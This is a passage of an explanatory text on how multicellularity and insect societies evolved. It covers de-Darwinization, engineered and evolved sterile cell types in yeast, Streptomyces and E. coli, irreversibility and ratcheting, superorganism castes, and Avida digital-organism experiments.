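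A few cancers can spread from one animal to another. Their cells descend from the first animal to have the cancer, not from the animal they now live in. One of these cancers spreads between dogs during mating and began in a dog that lived thousands of years ago. Tasmanian devils pass on facial tumours when they bite each other, and some clams and mussels catch a leukaemia-like cancer from cells in the seawater.

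Unlike ordinary tumours, these cancers have regained a line of inheritance that outlasts the host, so they can keep evolving from one host to the next, much like single-celled parasites. They are rare, probably because a cancer cell must survive the transfer to a new host and then avoid an immune system that usually rejects another animal's cells.

### A capacity instead of an amount

In Michod's account of fitness export, members lose fitness, whereas in Godfrey-Smith's account of de-Darwinization, they lose some of their capacity to evolve by natural selection.

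The rate at which members multiply is not enough to tell how Darwinian they are. Healthy skin cells keep dividing, but their divisions produce little lasting evolution. Bacteria in a newly founded clone may also multiply quickly while having almost no variation for selection to act on.

The timescale objection does not directly affect de-Darwinization, because although members and collectives have equal growth rates over the full life cycle, Godfrey-Smith does not claim that one growth rate falls as the other rises. Timescale still matters, however. A tumour evolves within one lifetime, while the body's somatic cells normally evolve nothing that lasts over many lifetimes, so whether cells have lost the capacity to evolve depends on the period considered.

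In *A levels-of-selection approach to evolutionary individuality*, Clarke (2016) argues for preferring capacities to measurements of actual selection. If every organism in one generation happened to leave the same number of offspring, there would be no selection among them, but they would still be individuals. Capacities also support predictions. For instance, an early germ line makes it unlikely that somatic cells will evolve independently of the body in future generations.

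The disadvantage is that nobody can measure a capacity directly. Clarke suggests estimating it from the share of selection that occurs between collectives:

between-group selection / (within-group selection + between-group selection)

The share rises from 0 to 1 as selection shifts to the collective. The formula uses absolute values because selection at the two levels can act in opposite directions. Pseudo-groups, whose members would do just as well outside them, can also have a high share, so Clarke counts a high share as evidence of individuality only when some mechanism, such as a bottleneck or policing, explains it.

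### Is losing the capacity to evolve enough?

Stopping members from evolving does not by itself make a collective useful. *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions* (Godfrey-Smith, 2006) adopts the philosopher Brett Calcott's distinction between aligning members' reproductive interests and generating a benefit. The two can conflict, because similar members have less reason to compete, but dividing labour requires members to differ.

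Cells can meet both requirements by having the same genes and responding differently to their surroundings. Cells at the edge of a clump and cells in the middle receive different signals, so they may behave differently without any genetic variation. De-Darwinization does not produce these differences, though it makes a division of labour safer. The differences need not be useful at first, but selection among collectives can improve them.

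Clarke also finds Godfrey-Smith's list of mechanisms too narrow. Immune systems, policing and physical boundaries can all affect whether selection acts on cells or on bodies, and different lineages rely on different combinations. Clarke therefore counts any mechanism that has this effect. The usual mechanisms are not sufficient either. A mule has a bottleneck, a germ line and an immune system, but it almost never has offspring, so mules cannot evolve as a population.

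Others have questioned the list of properties. In the reviews by Dennett and colleagues, the philosopher Daniel Dennett welcomes the idea of de-Darwinization but wants more weight on the difference between things that multiply and things that merely persist. That difference matters for early collectives because some, like the first *Pseudomonas* mats, could last longer without leaving offspring. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) agrees that reproductive competition is central but argues that the account also needs a version of "exchangeability", roughly, that one member could take another's place. These proposals would change how biologists score a population but keep the basic idea.

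### When a summary is good enough

If evolution among cells has little effect on what happens to a body, a biologist can often ignore it and follow the body instead. Bourrat based his 2023 account of individuality on a broader version of this idea. He argues that an individual is a coarse-grained description of its members, a summary that leaves out detail but still predicts what will happen.

His test compares two ways of predicting the future of a group:

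1. Predict what each member will do, then summarize the result.
2. Summarize the members first, then predict what the summary will do.

If the two answers are close enough, the summary works. Suppose three neighbouring cells swim at headings of 200, 220 and 240 degrees. Their average is 220, and no cell is more than 20 degrees from it, so treating them as one larger object gives a reasonable forecast. If the headings are 80, 240 and 350 degrees, the average is about 223, but one cell is 143 degrees away from it, so the summary would put the cells in the wrong place.

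Bourrat requires the same grouping to work for many traits, and in the different environments the cells are likely to encounter. Separate cells may swim together because they are all heading for the same food, for example, but scatter when a light comes on. This requirement may exclude the scaffolded patches, which look like reproducing individuals only while the environment keeps them apart. But if their environment were always patchy, the patches might still satisfy the requirement.

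Summarizing cells as a collective also reduces the number of calculations needed. If predicting one step for one object takes one calculation, 100 calculations can follow ten cells for ten steps, or two collectives for 50 steps. For a body with trillions of cells, following every cell over many generations is impossible in practice. Bourrat thinks this explains why biologists eventually give collectives a fitness of their own. On his view, a transition marks the point at which describing the collective becomes indispensable, rather than creating a new level of selection.

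The proposal explains how a body can usefully be treated as a unit even though its cells still evolve a little. For most purposes, a biologist studying a population of deer can ignore mutations in their skin, but not when studying a deer with a tumour, because treating that deer as a single unit leaves out the cells that may kill it.

It also makes individuality depend partly on the observer, because the acceptable error depends on the question and the achievable detail depends on the available instruments and computers. Bourrat accepts this but replies that limits on measurement and computation are real constraints, not merely preferences. That justifies using the summary but doesn't explain why a summary works for a horse and fails for a random handful of cells. Part of the explanation must lie in the organisms themselves, including the bottlenecks, germ lines and policing that limit evolution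 among their cells.

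## Sterile cell types built and evolved in yeast and bacteria

One kind of free-rider is a germ cell with a mutation that stops its descendants from becoming somatic cells. These non-differentiating mutants avoid the burden of making soma but may still benefit from the soma that other cells make.

Even a small reproductive disadvantage compounds quickly. Suppose every germ cell divides into a mother and a daughter, and one daughter in five becomes sterile. After one division, 100 germ cells become 180, while 100 mutants that produce no sterile cells become 200. The ratio of mutants to normal germ cells rises almost threefold after ten divisions and more than eightfold after 20.

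Biologists have studied both engineered and evolved microbial cell types that are sterile or grow slowly. Whether such a cell type lasts depends on what happens to the mutants that stop making it.

### Yeast with engineered helper cells

Soma has evolved in dozens of multicellular groups, but single-celled species appear to lack it. A common explanation is that sterile helpers provide no net benefit when cells live apart, because too little of the food they provide reaches the germ cells. Wahl and Murray (2016), in *Multicellularity makes somatic differentiation evolutionarily stable*, proposed instead that helpers can provide a net benefit but that non-differentiating mutants eliminate them. To test this, they engineered strains of baker's yeast that differed only in whether they produced soma and whether their cells stayed together.

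A germ cell in these strains becomes somatic when an enzyme called Cre cuts a piece out of its DNA. Wahl, in *Engineering terminal differentiation and division of labor*, describes how the switch works:

1. Only newborn daughter cells make Cre, so conversion happens at a set rate per division. The researchers adjust this rate with the hormone estradiol.
2. The missing DNA includes a gene for resistance to cycloheximide, a drug that slows growth. When the drug is present, converted cells divide slowly.
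3. Converted cells secrete invertase, an enzyme that breaks sucrose into simpler sugars. Nearby germ cells can then absorb these sugars.

A converted cell cannot get the lost DNA back, so the change is permanent. These somatic cells still divide a little, but another version of the switch stops growth completely by removing a gene essential for cell division.

Wahl and Murray found that making somatic cells could bring a net benefit even in yeast strains that lived as single cells. This counts against the common explanation that single-celled species lack somatic cells because the burden of making them outweighs the benefit. But mutants that didn't differentiate took over the single-celled populations. When the cells stayed together in clumps, the strain that produced somatic cells outcompeted the mutants.

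Clumping affects which cells get the sugar. Single cells floating in the same liquid have equal access to it, whether or not their own lineage makes invertase. In a clumping strain, a new mutant initially benefits from the somatic cells beside it, but its descendants eventually form their own clumps without soma, farther from the source of sugar than normal germ cells are. If one daughter in five becomes sterile, as in the example above, normal germ cells must divide about 18% faster than the mutants to keep up. Wahl's design also included a comparison in glucose, which yeast can absorb without invertase. Somatic cells are useless there, so the mutants should have the advantage.

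The researchers built the switch and the division of labour themselves, so the experiment shows that clumping can protect soma once it exists, but not how soma would evolve.

In *Can Unicellular Organisms Sequester a Germline?*, Vadlamudi and Aanen (2025) question whether single-celled species lack soma. Baker's yeast first ferments glucose into ethanol, then respires the ethanol when the glucose runs out. They hypothesize that only some cells keep dividing after this change, while most of the cells produced during fermentation quickly lose the ability to reproduce. Growth switches from exponential to linear at this stage, as it would if a fixed number of mother cells kept producing daughters that did not divide. This is weak evidence by itself, because a limited resource could also make growth linear. If the hypothesis is right, something must keep mutants that continue dividing from taking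 over, even though the cells live separately.

### Snowflake yeast and the purpose of dying cells

Yeast can also evolve a multicellular form without genetic engineering. In an experiment published in 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues let yeast settle in a tube of liquid and used only the bottom fraction to start the next culture. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so this procedure favoured them. Discover's *Yeast Can Evolve into Multicellular Organisms in a Few Short Months* reports that snowflake-shaped clusters evolved within 60 days in the experiment's ten lines.

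The result is easy to reproduce. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes the same procedure with a dairy yeast whose lineage split from baker's yeast about 100 million years ago. All ten populations evolved clusters within about 70 generations. Some of these clusters then joined together and sank faster, but fast-growing single cells could also join them and benefit.

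In *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, Ratcliff, Fankhauser and colleagues (2015) showed that a single mutation disabling the gene *ACE2* makes baker's yeast grow in snowflake-shaped clusters, because daughter cells no longer separate from their mothers. The cluster grows by branching until tension between the cells breaks off a branch, which becomes a new cluster. Every cell in that branch descends from the cell at its base, so each new cluster has passed through a single-cell bottleneck and consists of close relatives.

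Larger clusters also evolved a higher rate of cell death. Ratcliff's group interpreted this as a division of labour, in which dying cells leave no descendants but create weak points where the cluster can split, allowing it to produce more offspring.

*Geometry Shapes Evolution of Early Multicellularity* (Libby, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2014) uses a mathematical model to examine whether such deaths could be beneficial. Death splits clusters into smaller ones that sink more slowly, which is a disadvantage when selection favours fast sinking. But the branching shape leaves little room for new cells inside a large cluster. In the model, more frequent death relieved this crowding, and the population could end up with more cells in total. When selection favoured clusters of a particular size, extra death could increase both the number of cells and the number of clusters, even though the dying cells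 lost their own reproduction.

Cell death may instead be only a by-product of living in large clusters, where cells are crowded and may be under stress. Tension can break a cluster without a dead cell, which makes this explanation more plausible. The model shows that extra death could be useful, but not that selection increased it for that reason. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by reducing cell death without changing cluster size or cell shape, then measuring how well the clusters reproduce.

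Even if the deaths are useful, they are a limited form of soma, because a yeast cell that creates a weak point contributes by dying, while a *Volvox* somatic cell works for the colony throughout its life. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* uses snowflake yeast as a model of "undifferentiated multicellularity", meaning multicellularity without specialized cell types.

Ratcliff's group has continued selecting for size in the Multicellularity Long Term Evolution Experiment. Clusters have become larger and tougher, partly because their branches have become entangled. According to the John Templeton Foundation's description of a grant for the research, the group's central hypothesis is that entanglement naturally divides cells into reproductive and non-reproductive ones. For example, cells trapped in the interior might survive but rarely end up in a piece that breaks off. A mutation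 in a trapped cell would not easily free it, so physical position might restrain mutants before any genetic control evolved. The grant is meant to fund tests of this hypothesis, which the larger clusters alone do not establish.

*Stochastic phenotypic switching arises in response to directional selection* reports an experiment in which multicellular yeast evolved random switching between forms. This switching is another possible starting point for specialized cells, since many theories propose that cell types begin with such variation, but it does not itself divide cells into those that reproduce and those that do not.

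### Streptomyces cells that lose part of their chromosome

*Streptomyces* are soil bacteria that produce most of the antibiotics doctors use. *Colony politics to chemical warfare* describes how a colony grows from a single spore into a branching network of filaments, then produces new spores on filaments that rise into the air. Antibiotics protect the colony's space from competitors, but according to *Considering internal conflict in the face of natural product biosynthesis*, making antibiotics and making spores both take a lot of energy and raw material.

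In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found that *Streptomyces coelicolor* divides antibiotic production and spore formation among its cells through mutation. According to the summary in *Integrating perspectives in actinomycete research*, up to 2% of the cells in a colony undergo large rearrangements at the ends of their chromosome, which can remove as many as 1,000 genes. The altered cells make more antibiotic but are much worse at forming spores. Different cells lose different genes, so together they produce a more varied mixture of antibiotics than the original strain could.

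The altered cells cannot recover the missing genes. Their lineages also keep deteriorating, a process that *Mutational meltdown of putative microbial altruists in Streptomyces coelicolor colonies* calls mutational meltdown. Few altered cells get through each round of spore formation, and every new colony produces its own. The colony therefore inherits a chromosome that is likely to break, rather than one that is already broken.

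A non-differentiating mutant in this species would have a more stable chromosome and lose fewer descendants to antibiotic production. However, a colony grows from one spore and its cells remain physically connected, so a stable mutant would soon start colonies that lacked specialized antibiotic producers. Those colonies might then be outcompeted by neighbouring colonies.

Colizzi, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) simulated this competition in *Evolution of genome fragility enables microbial division of labor*. Their bacteria live on a 300-by-300 grid, and each has a chromosome made up of growth genes, antibiotic genes and fragile sites. Each time a bacterium divides, every fragile site has a 1% chance of deleting everything from its position to the right-hand end of the chromosome. A growth cycle lasts 2,500 time steps, after which a random 0.1% of cells survive to start the next cycle.

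The number of growth genes, g, determines what a cell does:

- Rate of division: proportional to g / (g + 10)
- Rate of antibiotic production: proportional to exp(−g)

A cell with ten growth genes divides at half the maximum rate and makes almost no antibiotic. If a single deletion removes all ten but leaves the antibiotic genes, the cell becomes a sterile specialist. It stops dividing, and its antibiotic production rises about 22,000-fold.

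The simulations started with chromosomes of ten genes and no fragile sites. Over at least 500 growth cycles, the bacteria acquired about ten fragile sites, about ten growth genes and between 30 and 130 antibiotic genes. The growth genes gathered near the right-hand end of the chromosome, with the fragile sites just to their left, so most large deletions removed growth genes and spared many of the antibiotic genes. With ten fragile sites, about one division in ten would produce such a deletion.

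The position of the fragile sites is much better evidence that selection favoured them than their presence, which is weak evidence because the model creates a new site in about 1% of divisions. A break at the far right of the chromosome would do almost no damage, yet the sites evolved to sit where a break would sterilize the cell. Cells that lost their fragile sites could become non-differentiating mutants, but the division of labour persisted because antibiotic diversity helped colonies compete.

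The result depends on the assumption that growth genes suppress antibiotic production. Colizzi and colleagues based this assumption on the finding that real deletions reduce growth and increase antibiotic production, but they left out the ways cells adjust both activities without mutating. A direct test would compete normal colonies of the living species against a strain with stable chromosome ends.

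### E. coli with a limited number of divisions

Engineers often want bacteria to make a product that is useless to the bacteria. Making it slows their growth, so mutants that stop making it soon take over. Williams and Murray (2022), in *Integrase-mediated differentiation circuits improve evolutionary stability of burdensome and toxic functions*, tried to prevent this by separating reproduction from production in *E. coli*. Their progenitor cells divide without making the product, and some of them turn into producer cells that can divide only a limited number of times.

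An enzyme called an integrase makes the change by irreversibly rearranging the cell's DNA. The rearrangement completes a gene that turns on production and removes a gene that the cell needs to copy a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. This plasmid carries resistance to the antibiotic chloramphenicol. The producer cell divides its remaining copies among its descendants, which stop growing in chloramphenicol once they have no copies left. For example, a cell with 16 copies could divide four times before its descendants had only one copy each.

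A mutation that stops production no longer spreads easily. It has no effect in a progenitor, which produces nothing, and in a producer it dies out after a few divisions. But mutations that stop progenitors from turning into producers still have an advantage, because differentiation has the same effect on a progenitor's lineage as death.

To delay these mutants, Williams and Murray built a second version with two copies of the switch. Each copy carried half of the gene needed to maintain the plasmid, so activating either one limited the cell's divisions. A progenitor then needed two mutations to escape differentiation completely.

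They tested the circuits with a green fluorescent protein as the product, diluting the cultures 50-fold every eight hours for 128 hours, or about 88 doublings. The table gives total production compared with an ordinary strain that had one copy of the production gene active in every cell. The circuits' figures are from the differentiation rates that worked best. In the ordinary strain, the lower level of production slowed growth by about 11% and the higher level by about 57%.

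| Strain | Lower burden | Higher burden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strain with two active copies | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| One switch, unlimited divisions | 1.56 | 2.1 |
| One switch, limited divisions | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| Two switches, unlimited divisions | 1.53 | 2.17 |
| Two switches, limited divisions | 1.66 | 2.86 |

Limiting the producers' divisions was worthwhile mainly when production put a heavy burden on the cells and the cells had two switches. When the burden was light, the ordinary strain with a spare copy did better than every circuit. Limiting divisions also reduces output, because each producer leaves fewer descendants to make the protein.

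The researchers examined the surviving cells under the conditions where production had fallen most, which were a high burden and the fastest differentiation. In the ordinary strains, fewer than 1% of cells still produced the protein. With one switch and limited divisions, non-differentiating mutants made up at least 99.8% of the population in all three cultures checked. With two switches, between 26% and 74% of cells could still differentiate or produce. The second switch had delayed the loss of these cells, but mutants still made up 21% to 71% of the population.

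The switch itself caused many of the mutations. The integrase sometimes flipped a piece of DNA instead of removing it, which left the cell unable to differentiate but still able to maintain its plasmid. Slower differentiation gave mutants a smaller advantage and made production last longer, but left fewer producers at any one time. Total production was highest at an intermediate differentiation rate.

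Clumping solved this problem in yeast because invertase from the somatic cells feeds the germ cells, so clumps with soma can outgrow clumps without it. Clumping would not solve it in *E. coli*, because the fluorescent protein does not help the cells grow and a clump of non-differentiating mutants would grow faster.

Glass, Bren and colleagues (2024) instead linked differentiation in *E. coli* to a trait the cell itself needs, so a mutant that stops differentiating also loses a benefit. This suppressed such mutants without requiring cells to stay together. The approach requires a suitable trait, whereas Williams and Murray's circuit can drive expression of almost any gene product, including a toxic protein.

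Engineers are also getting better at controlling the proportion of each cell type. Nanowerk (2026) reports a system in which one founder cell produces several types in programmed ratios. This could help engineers choose the most productive rate of differentiation, but it would not by itself remove the advantage of a mutant whose differentiation switch had failed.

### How the mutants are kept in check

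| Cells that give up reproduction | Designed or evolved | Can they change back? | What suppresses non-differentiating mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast that secretes invertase | Designed | No | Clumping gives normal germ cells better access to sugar |
| Dying cells in snowflake yeast | Evolved, perhaps as a by-product | No | Possibly crowding in clusters that split too rarely |
| *Streptomyces* with large deletions | Evolved | No | Probably competition between colonies |
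| *E. coli* with limited divisions | Designed | No | Nothing permanent; a second switch delays them |

A population can lose a sterile cell type even when each sterile cell is permanently sterile. The engineered yeast's somatic cells could not regain their lost DNA, but single-celled populations still lost their soma because the mutants that stopped producing it arose among germ cells that had never converted. Cells in the *Pseudomonas* lines could mutate back and forth between types, but the alternation lasted because Hammerschmidt and colleagues ended every line that failed to complete it.

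## When sterility becomes irreversible

Sterility can be permanent in a cell without being permanent in its lineage, as the engineered yeast showed. Biologists use the word "irreversible" for several conditions that need not occur together:

- **A member does not reproduce, but could.** Some wasps spend months as helpers and then become breeders.
- **A member can never reproduce.** It may be dead, unable to divide, or able to produce only more somatic cells.
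- **A lineage can no longer live outside the collective.** This concerns what descendants could do, including any mutants among them.

### From idle ovaries to no ovaries

In *Polistes* paper wasps, a dominant female lays the eggs and the ovaries of lower-ranking females shrink, but the change is temporary. Boomsma and Gawne (2018) explain in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return* that when the dominant female disappears, the others compete to replace her. Similarly, in sweat bees, a female founds a nest and some of her daughters stay to help but may still breed later.

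In the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, some cells become permanently sterile, but the lineage can still live as single cells. The cells live separately as amoebae until food runs out, then gather into a slug. Some die while forming a stalk, and the others become spores. Each surviving spore releases an amoeba that feeds and divides by itself.

| Member that does not reproduce | Could it reproduce later? | What its lineage can do alone |
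|---|---|---|
| *Polistes* helper | Yes | One female can start a nest |
| Sweat-bee helper | Often | Some species have become solitary |
| *Dictyostelium* stalk cell | No | Single amoebae feed and divide |
| *Anabaena* heterocyst | No | Other cells can grow without heterocysts if the water supplies nitrogen compounds |
| *Volvox carteri* somatic cell | No, unless *regA* fails | No known wild population lives as single cells |
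| Bumblebee worker | Sons only | A queen starts a nest alone but then needs workers |
| Ant worker without ovaries, as in *Pheidole* | No | No known ant species is solitary |

In *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation*, Gao, Park and colleagues distinguish sterile cells that cannot divide, such as heterocysts, from those that divide but produce only more soma, such as human skin cells. The second kind is puzzling because a body could in principle turn those cells back into germ cells before it reproduces. Similarly, the same growing tip of a plant can produce leaves for a time and then flowers.

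Gao and colleagues modelled an organism that starts as one germ cell and doubles its number of cells with each round of division. At every division, a daughter cell may take a different role from its parent. Somatic cells speed up growth, but changing roles slows it. When the organism matures, each germ cell founds a new organism and the somatic cells die.

When cells could change roles without penalty, reversible soma always won, because the share of germ cells can only fall when soma is permanent. If 10% of germ cells' daughters become somatic in each round of division, the organism has only 10% soma after the first round, when helpers would be most useful, and only 35% germ cells after the tenth. With reversible soma, an organism can have many helpers early and many germ cells at the end.

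Permanent soma evolved in the model only if switching roles carried a penalty and a few somatic cells were enough to help the organism. The organism also had to be large, with at least 64 cells when the penalty was the same for switching in either direction. Such a penalty is realistic, because in studies of heterocysts, between 23% and 74% of a cell's proteins changed in abundance when it took on that role.

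The size threshold roughly matches the volvocine algae, but it depends on all the cells dividing at the same time. When Gao and colleagues let cells divide at different times, permanent soma evolved much less often and required larger organisms. In the model, the chance of changing roles also stays constant throughout the organism's life. An organism that was all soma until the last division and then all germ would do better than any with a constant chance, though the researchers know of no species that develops this way.

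### How group life can become a ratchet

Simple groups of cells evolve easily and can disappear just as easily. *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* (Libby, Conlin and colleagues, 2016) cites experiments in which clustering yeast had about 10% lower fitness than single cells when nothing selected for fast sinking. Sticky *Pseudomonas* cells had about 20% lower fitness than smooth ones when they did not need to reach the surface. If conditions stop favouring groups, cells that return to living alone should take over.

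Libby and Ratcliff proposed in *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity* (2014) that cells can acquire traits that entrench them in group life. A ratchet turns in only one direction. NASA's *How did multicellular life evolve* describes ratcheting traits as helping cells in a group but harming cells living alone.

The 2016 model has two types of cell, grouped and solitary, and an environment that alternates between favouring one and favouring the other. In each generation every cell survives. A cell of the favoured type also produces one new cell, while a cell of the other type produces slightly less than one on average. The shortfall, c, is the favoured type's advantage. Each new cell has a probability p of being the opposite type to its parent. The number of grouped cells in the next generation is therefore the sum of:

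- the grouped cells already present
- their offspring that stay grouped
- the offspring of solitary cells that switch to group life

The number of solitary cells follows the same rule with the types reversed.

**Mutations that lower fitness after reverting.** Libby and colleagues simulated populations growing from 100 cells to 100,000, then kept 100 cells at random and repeated the process. A useful mutation raised a grouped cell's fitness by an amount s when conditions favoured groups, and by a fifth of s when they did not. A useful mutation that was also ratcheting lowered the fitness of any solitary descendant by s.

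The average mutation had an s of about 0.03. Suppose solitary cells begin with an advantage of 0.1 in the conditions that suit them. The average ratcheting mutation reduces that advantage by about 0.034, so three of them eliminate it. If the mutations didn't harm solitary cells, it would take about 18. Once the advantage is gone, a cell that reverts does worse in both environments. But when the starting advantage was 0.5, the simulations were too short for ratcheting to make a difference.

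Mutations that make reverting to solitary life rare can spread while conditions favour groups, because solitary offspring are then at a disadvantage and lineages that produce fewer of them grow faster. In simulations of this process, the switching probability fell from 0.1 to about 0.001. Reducing it further would have brought little extra benefit.

Alternating conditions can favour frequent switching instead. When each environment lasted ten generations and each type had an advantage of 0.1 in the environment that favoured it, the best switching probability was about 0.2. The model's main numerical result is that this probability is very sensitive to the types' advantages. It dropped below one in a million when the solitary type's advantage fell to 0.07 and the grouped type's stayed at 0.1.

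The drop is so large because the original benefit of switching was small. In the model, a population that switched at the best rate grew only about 0.07% faster per generation than one that never switched. A slight overall advantage for grouped cells is enough to outweigh that benefit. A mutation that makes reverting costly can therefore create selection for mutations that make reverting rare. Rare reverting also makes the costly mutations more likely, because a lineage that seldom reverts spends more time as grouped cells and has more chances to acquire them.

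These results show what would happen if ratcheting mutations were common, but nobody has established that they are. The simulations also assume that a mutation harms solitary cells exactly as much as it helps grouped ones. Libby and colleagues suggest that the high rate of cell death in snowflake yeast may be a ratcheting trait, since dying is presumably useless to a cell living alone. They propose testing such traits by competing cells that have them against cells that don't, both in groups and alone.

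Ratcheting would harm an organism that needs to live both as single cells and as a group. *Dictyostelium* must return to single cells to benefit from the new places its spores reach. The *Pseudomonas* lines also had to alternate between the two, and they evolved to switch more reliably instead of becoming entrenched in group life.

When a cell reverts to living alone, its counterfactual fitness becomes its actual fitness. If this fitness is low enough, revertants cannot take over. Bourrat and colleagues reject fitness export but accept ratcheting as one explanation for transitions. They also interpret the slower of the two kinds of ratcheting as tradeoff breaking, because a rare mutation changes which combinations of traits the lineage can reach.

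### Lifelong castes as the point of no return

For insects, Boomsma and Gawne place the irreversible step at the point where every colony member belongs to one physically distinct caste for life. They call such a colony a superorganism, following the biologist William Morton Wheeler, who compared insect colonies to organisms in 1911. By this standard, ants, higher termites, yellowjackets and their close relatives, and the group containing honeybees, bumblebees and stingless bees have made the transition. Paper wasps and sweat bees have not, although many biologists call all of these insects "eusocial".

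Their criterion is mating, not egg laying. A honeybee worker can have sons, but because she never mates, she cannot produce the daughters that a new colony needs. Boomsma and Gawne describe three steps:

1. Some individuals specialize in founding nests and breeding.
2. Some of their offspring become helpers with permanently reduced fertility, such as the soldiers of certain termites.
3. Every member becomes either a breeder or a helper that never mates.

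Before the third step, some helpers can still mate and raise offspring of both sexes, and do so when they get the chance. Afterwards, no member can complete the life cycle alone. Queens and workers can then evolve along separate developmental pathways, each relying on abilities that only the other has. Boomsma and Gawne argue that this requires a small benefit from helping to persist for very many generations, which is why they consider lifelong monogamy a precondition.

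Boomsma and Gawne do not require low conflict for a colony to count as a new kind of individual. Honeybee workers kill their brothers, and queens kill rival queens, but neither behaviour restores a worker's ability to mate. West and colleagues disagree, and think that *Melipona* bees have too much conflict to qualify. *Melipona* are stingless bees, which Boomsma and Gawne think passed the point of no return long ago. The two criteria measure different things, since permanent castes indicate whether members can leave, while conflict affects how well the colony works if they stay.

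Boomsma and Gawne also make irreversibility part of the definition of a major transition. They treat it as an assumption that evidence could overturn, which keeps the claim from being true merely by definition. The test is whether any lineage with lifelong castes has reversed the transition.

### Lineages that went back

Reversals are common where helpers can still breed. In 2002 Bryan Danforth inferred from the family tree of sweat bees that eusociality had evolved three times in the group and that lineages had returned to solitary life as many as 12 times. Boomsma and Gawne report no return to the ancestral system of flexible helpers in the four groups with lifelong castes.

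The contrast is stronger than it looks from the numbers alone, because ants have been social for over 100 million years, much longer than sweat bees, and include more than 14,000 known species. But four origins are a small sample, and a solitary descendant could have evolved and died out without leaving a trace.

Some parasitic ants complicate the claim of irreversibility because they have lost their workers and live in the colonies of other ant species. Boomsma and Gawne class such cases as reductions rather than reversals. That is fair, since the parasites still depend on another species' workers, but it limits the claim to lineages that feed and raise their own young.

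Some ant species, such as those of the genus *Dinoponera*, have no queen caste, and certain workers mate and lay fertilized eggs. If these workers regained an ability their ancestors had lost, then the loss of mating is reversible. If their ancestors never lost it, then lifelong unmated workers were not universal among early ants. These species still live in colonies, so the evidence that ants cannot return to solitary life is stronger than the evidence that their castes are fixed.

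Multicellular life shows similar reversals. Bettina Schirrmeister and colleagues concluded in 2011 that cyanobacteria had returned to single-celled life at least five times. Yeasts, which are single-celled fungi, evolved repeatedly from filamentous ancestors. Among the volvocine algae, one branch of *Eudorina* lost its somatic cells but remained colonial, so having a few permanently sterile cells evidently does not prevent a lineage from later losing them.

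No animal is known to have returned to living as free single cells. Myxozoans, parasitic relatives of jellyfish, have become extremely simple but are still multicellular. Transmissible cancers come closer, but they need a host, much as ants without workers need another colony.

### Does division of labour lock members in?

A cell that leaves a group with specialized members must do every job itself, including any that its ancestors gave up. This suggests that division of labour should make group life harder to reverse than clumping alone does.

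In *Division of labor promotes the entrenchment of multicellularity*, Conlin, Goldsby and colleagues (2023) found support for this idea in digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. Their digital cells faced a tradeoff between being productive and keeping their inherited information accurate. Groups often avoided this tradeoff by evolving a reproductive division of labour. Because single cells could not avoid the tradeoff, mutants that reverted to living alone tended to be much less fit than the groups they came from.

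The result is direct evidence about reversion because the researchers could examine the revertants. It does not show how often the same thing happens in living organisms, where the tradeoffs differ and a lone cell may have other options. The comparisons among insects and algae fit the idea but cannot show that division of labour is the cause. Lineages with lifelong castes also tend to have larger colonies, and large size could make a return to solitary life difficult for other reasons. To test the idea in the laboratory, researchers would have to evolve similar groups with and without specialized cells, then compare how easily each reverts when conditions favour single cells.

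### Separating members from the collective

Researchers can test dependence by removing members from a collective and observing them. *The Evolution of Interdependent Cell Cycles During the Transition to Multicellularity* (Papoli Yazdi, Siddiq and colleagues) suggests testing separately whether a single cell can survive alone and whether it can reproduce alone. A somatic cell of *V. carteri* cannot divide and dies within days even in its colony, so researchers have little to measure except its survival outside the colony. A paper wasp helper needs a longer test, because her ovaries take time to recover.

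Counterfactual fitness is useful even to biologists who reject fitness export, because they can use it to measure dependence without claiming that the collective received the fitness that the member lost. Repeating the measurement over many generations would show whether the dependence was growing. In the ratchet model, the measurement would also help predict whether the group could survive a period that favoured solitary life.

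The result depends heavily on how researchers separate the members. *Tetrahymena* is a single-celled organism, but its cells die quickly if too few share the same liquid, because a chemical signal that they produce and need becomes too dilute. A lone *Tetrahymena* cell would fail the test despite never having belonged to a multicellular body. Researchers could avoid this mistake by preventing the cells from sticking together while keeping their density the same.

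Many animal cells kill themselves when signals from their neighbours stop, but may survive if researchers supply the signals artificially. The test must therefore specify what conditions count as "alone" and how large the separated piece is. A *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, can regrow from half its body, but Papoli Yazdi and colleagues note that no single *Hydra* cell can normally regrow the whole animal.

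Separating ordinary members also cannot show what rare mutants could do. Suppose one cell in a million carries a mutation that lets it live and reproduce alone. A test of 100 separated cells would almost certainly find none, and the lineage would appear completely dependent, yet a pond of a billion cells would contain about 1,000 such mutants. To find out whether a lineage can return to solitary life, researchers need to search large populations for these mutants and measure how well they grow. This would give separate estimates of how rare reversion has become and how much it reduces growth.

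## Self-replicating programs that evolved non-reproducing members

Researchers can read every genome in a digital population and rerun its evolution from the start, whereas finding one rare mutant among a billion pond algae is hard. Conlin and colleagues used these advantages to study how groups of digital cells revert to living alone. In earlier experiments with similar programs, all the cells could reproduce at first, but some of their descendants could not.

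Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, is the most widely used system for studying digital organisms. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that a program in Avida reproduces by copying its own instructions, one at a time, into new memory. Copying errors create variation, which later copies inherit. Memory and processor time are limited, so programs that copy themselves faster displace the others. *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* points out that Avida therefore has everything that evolution by natural selection requires. Researchers decide which tasks earn a program extra processor time, but they do not write the programs that evolve to perform them.

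### Work that damages the genome

*The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) used software based on Avida to test one explanation for the evolution of soma. In living cells, the reactions that release energy also produce molecules that can damage DNA. A body could protect its genes by leaving this "dirty work" to some cells while others stay less metabolically active and produce the next generation.

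The experiment had 400 collectives of digital cells, which competed for space:

1. A collective starts as one cell and grows to at most 25.
2. Its cells earn resources by performing up to nine logic functions on binary numbers. Each function draws on its own limited supply, so a collective that performs more kinds of function earns faster.
3. When a collective has 500 units of resource, the software picks one of its fertile cells at random to found a new collective, which replaces one of the others.

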